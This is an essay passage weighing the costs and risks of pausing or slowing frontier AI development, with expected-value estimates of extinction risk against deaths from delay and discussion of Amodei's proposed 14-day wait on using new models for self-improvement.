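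Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards was dangerously fast. If the pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce a pause, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A badly designed pause could also slow useful applications without reducing the real dangers, and poor people would be among those who lost most.

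Suppose a year's delay has a 60% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, a 30% chance of leaving it unchanged, and a 10% chance of raising it by 2 points. On average, it cuts the risk by 0.4 points, more than 30 times the reduction needed to offset a million deaths caused by the delay. But if the chances of cutting and raising the risk were 30% and 40%, the delay would raise it by half a point on average, as well as causing the million deaths. Because the break-even reduction is so small, whether a delay makes AI safer at all matters much more than exactly how many people would die from it.

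The design of a slowdown therefore deserves at least as much attention as its length. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, then an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and finally, if possible, one with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Keeping China behind might prevent a less careful developer from taking the lead, but it also limits how far American companies could slow down without China's agreement.

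As a modest first step, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff to security work in the meantime. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it can improve itself, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

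If a year's delay leads to a million deaths, a 14-day delay leads to about 38,000, and the wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.0005 percentage points. The actual number of deaths may be lower, because the restriction applies to Anthropic's research on later models and doesn't stop the company from offering the new one to a clinic in Nairobi. Poorer people have good reason to prefer this kind of slowdown to one that keeps finished and well-tested models away from them.
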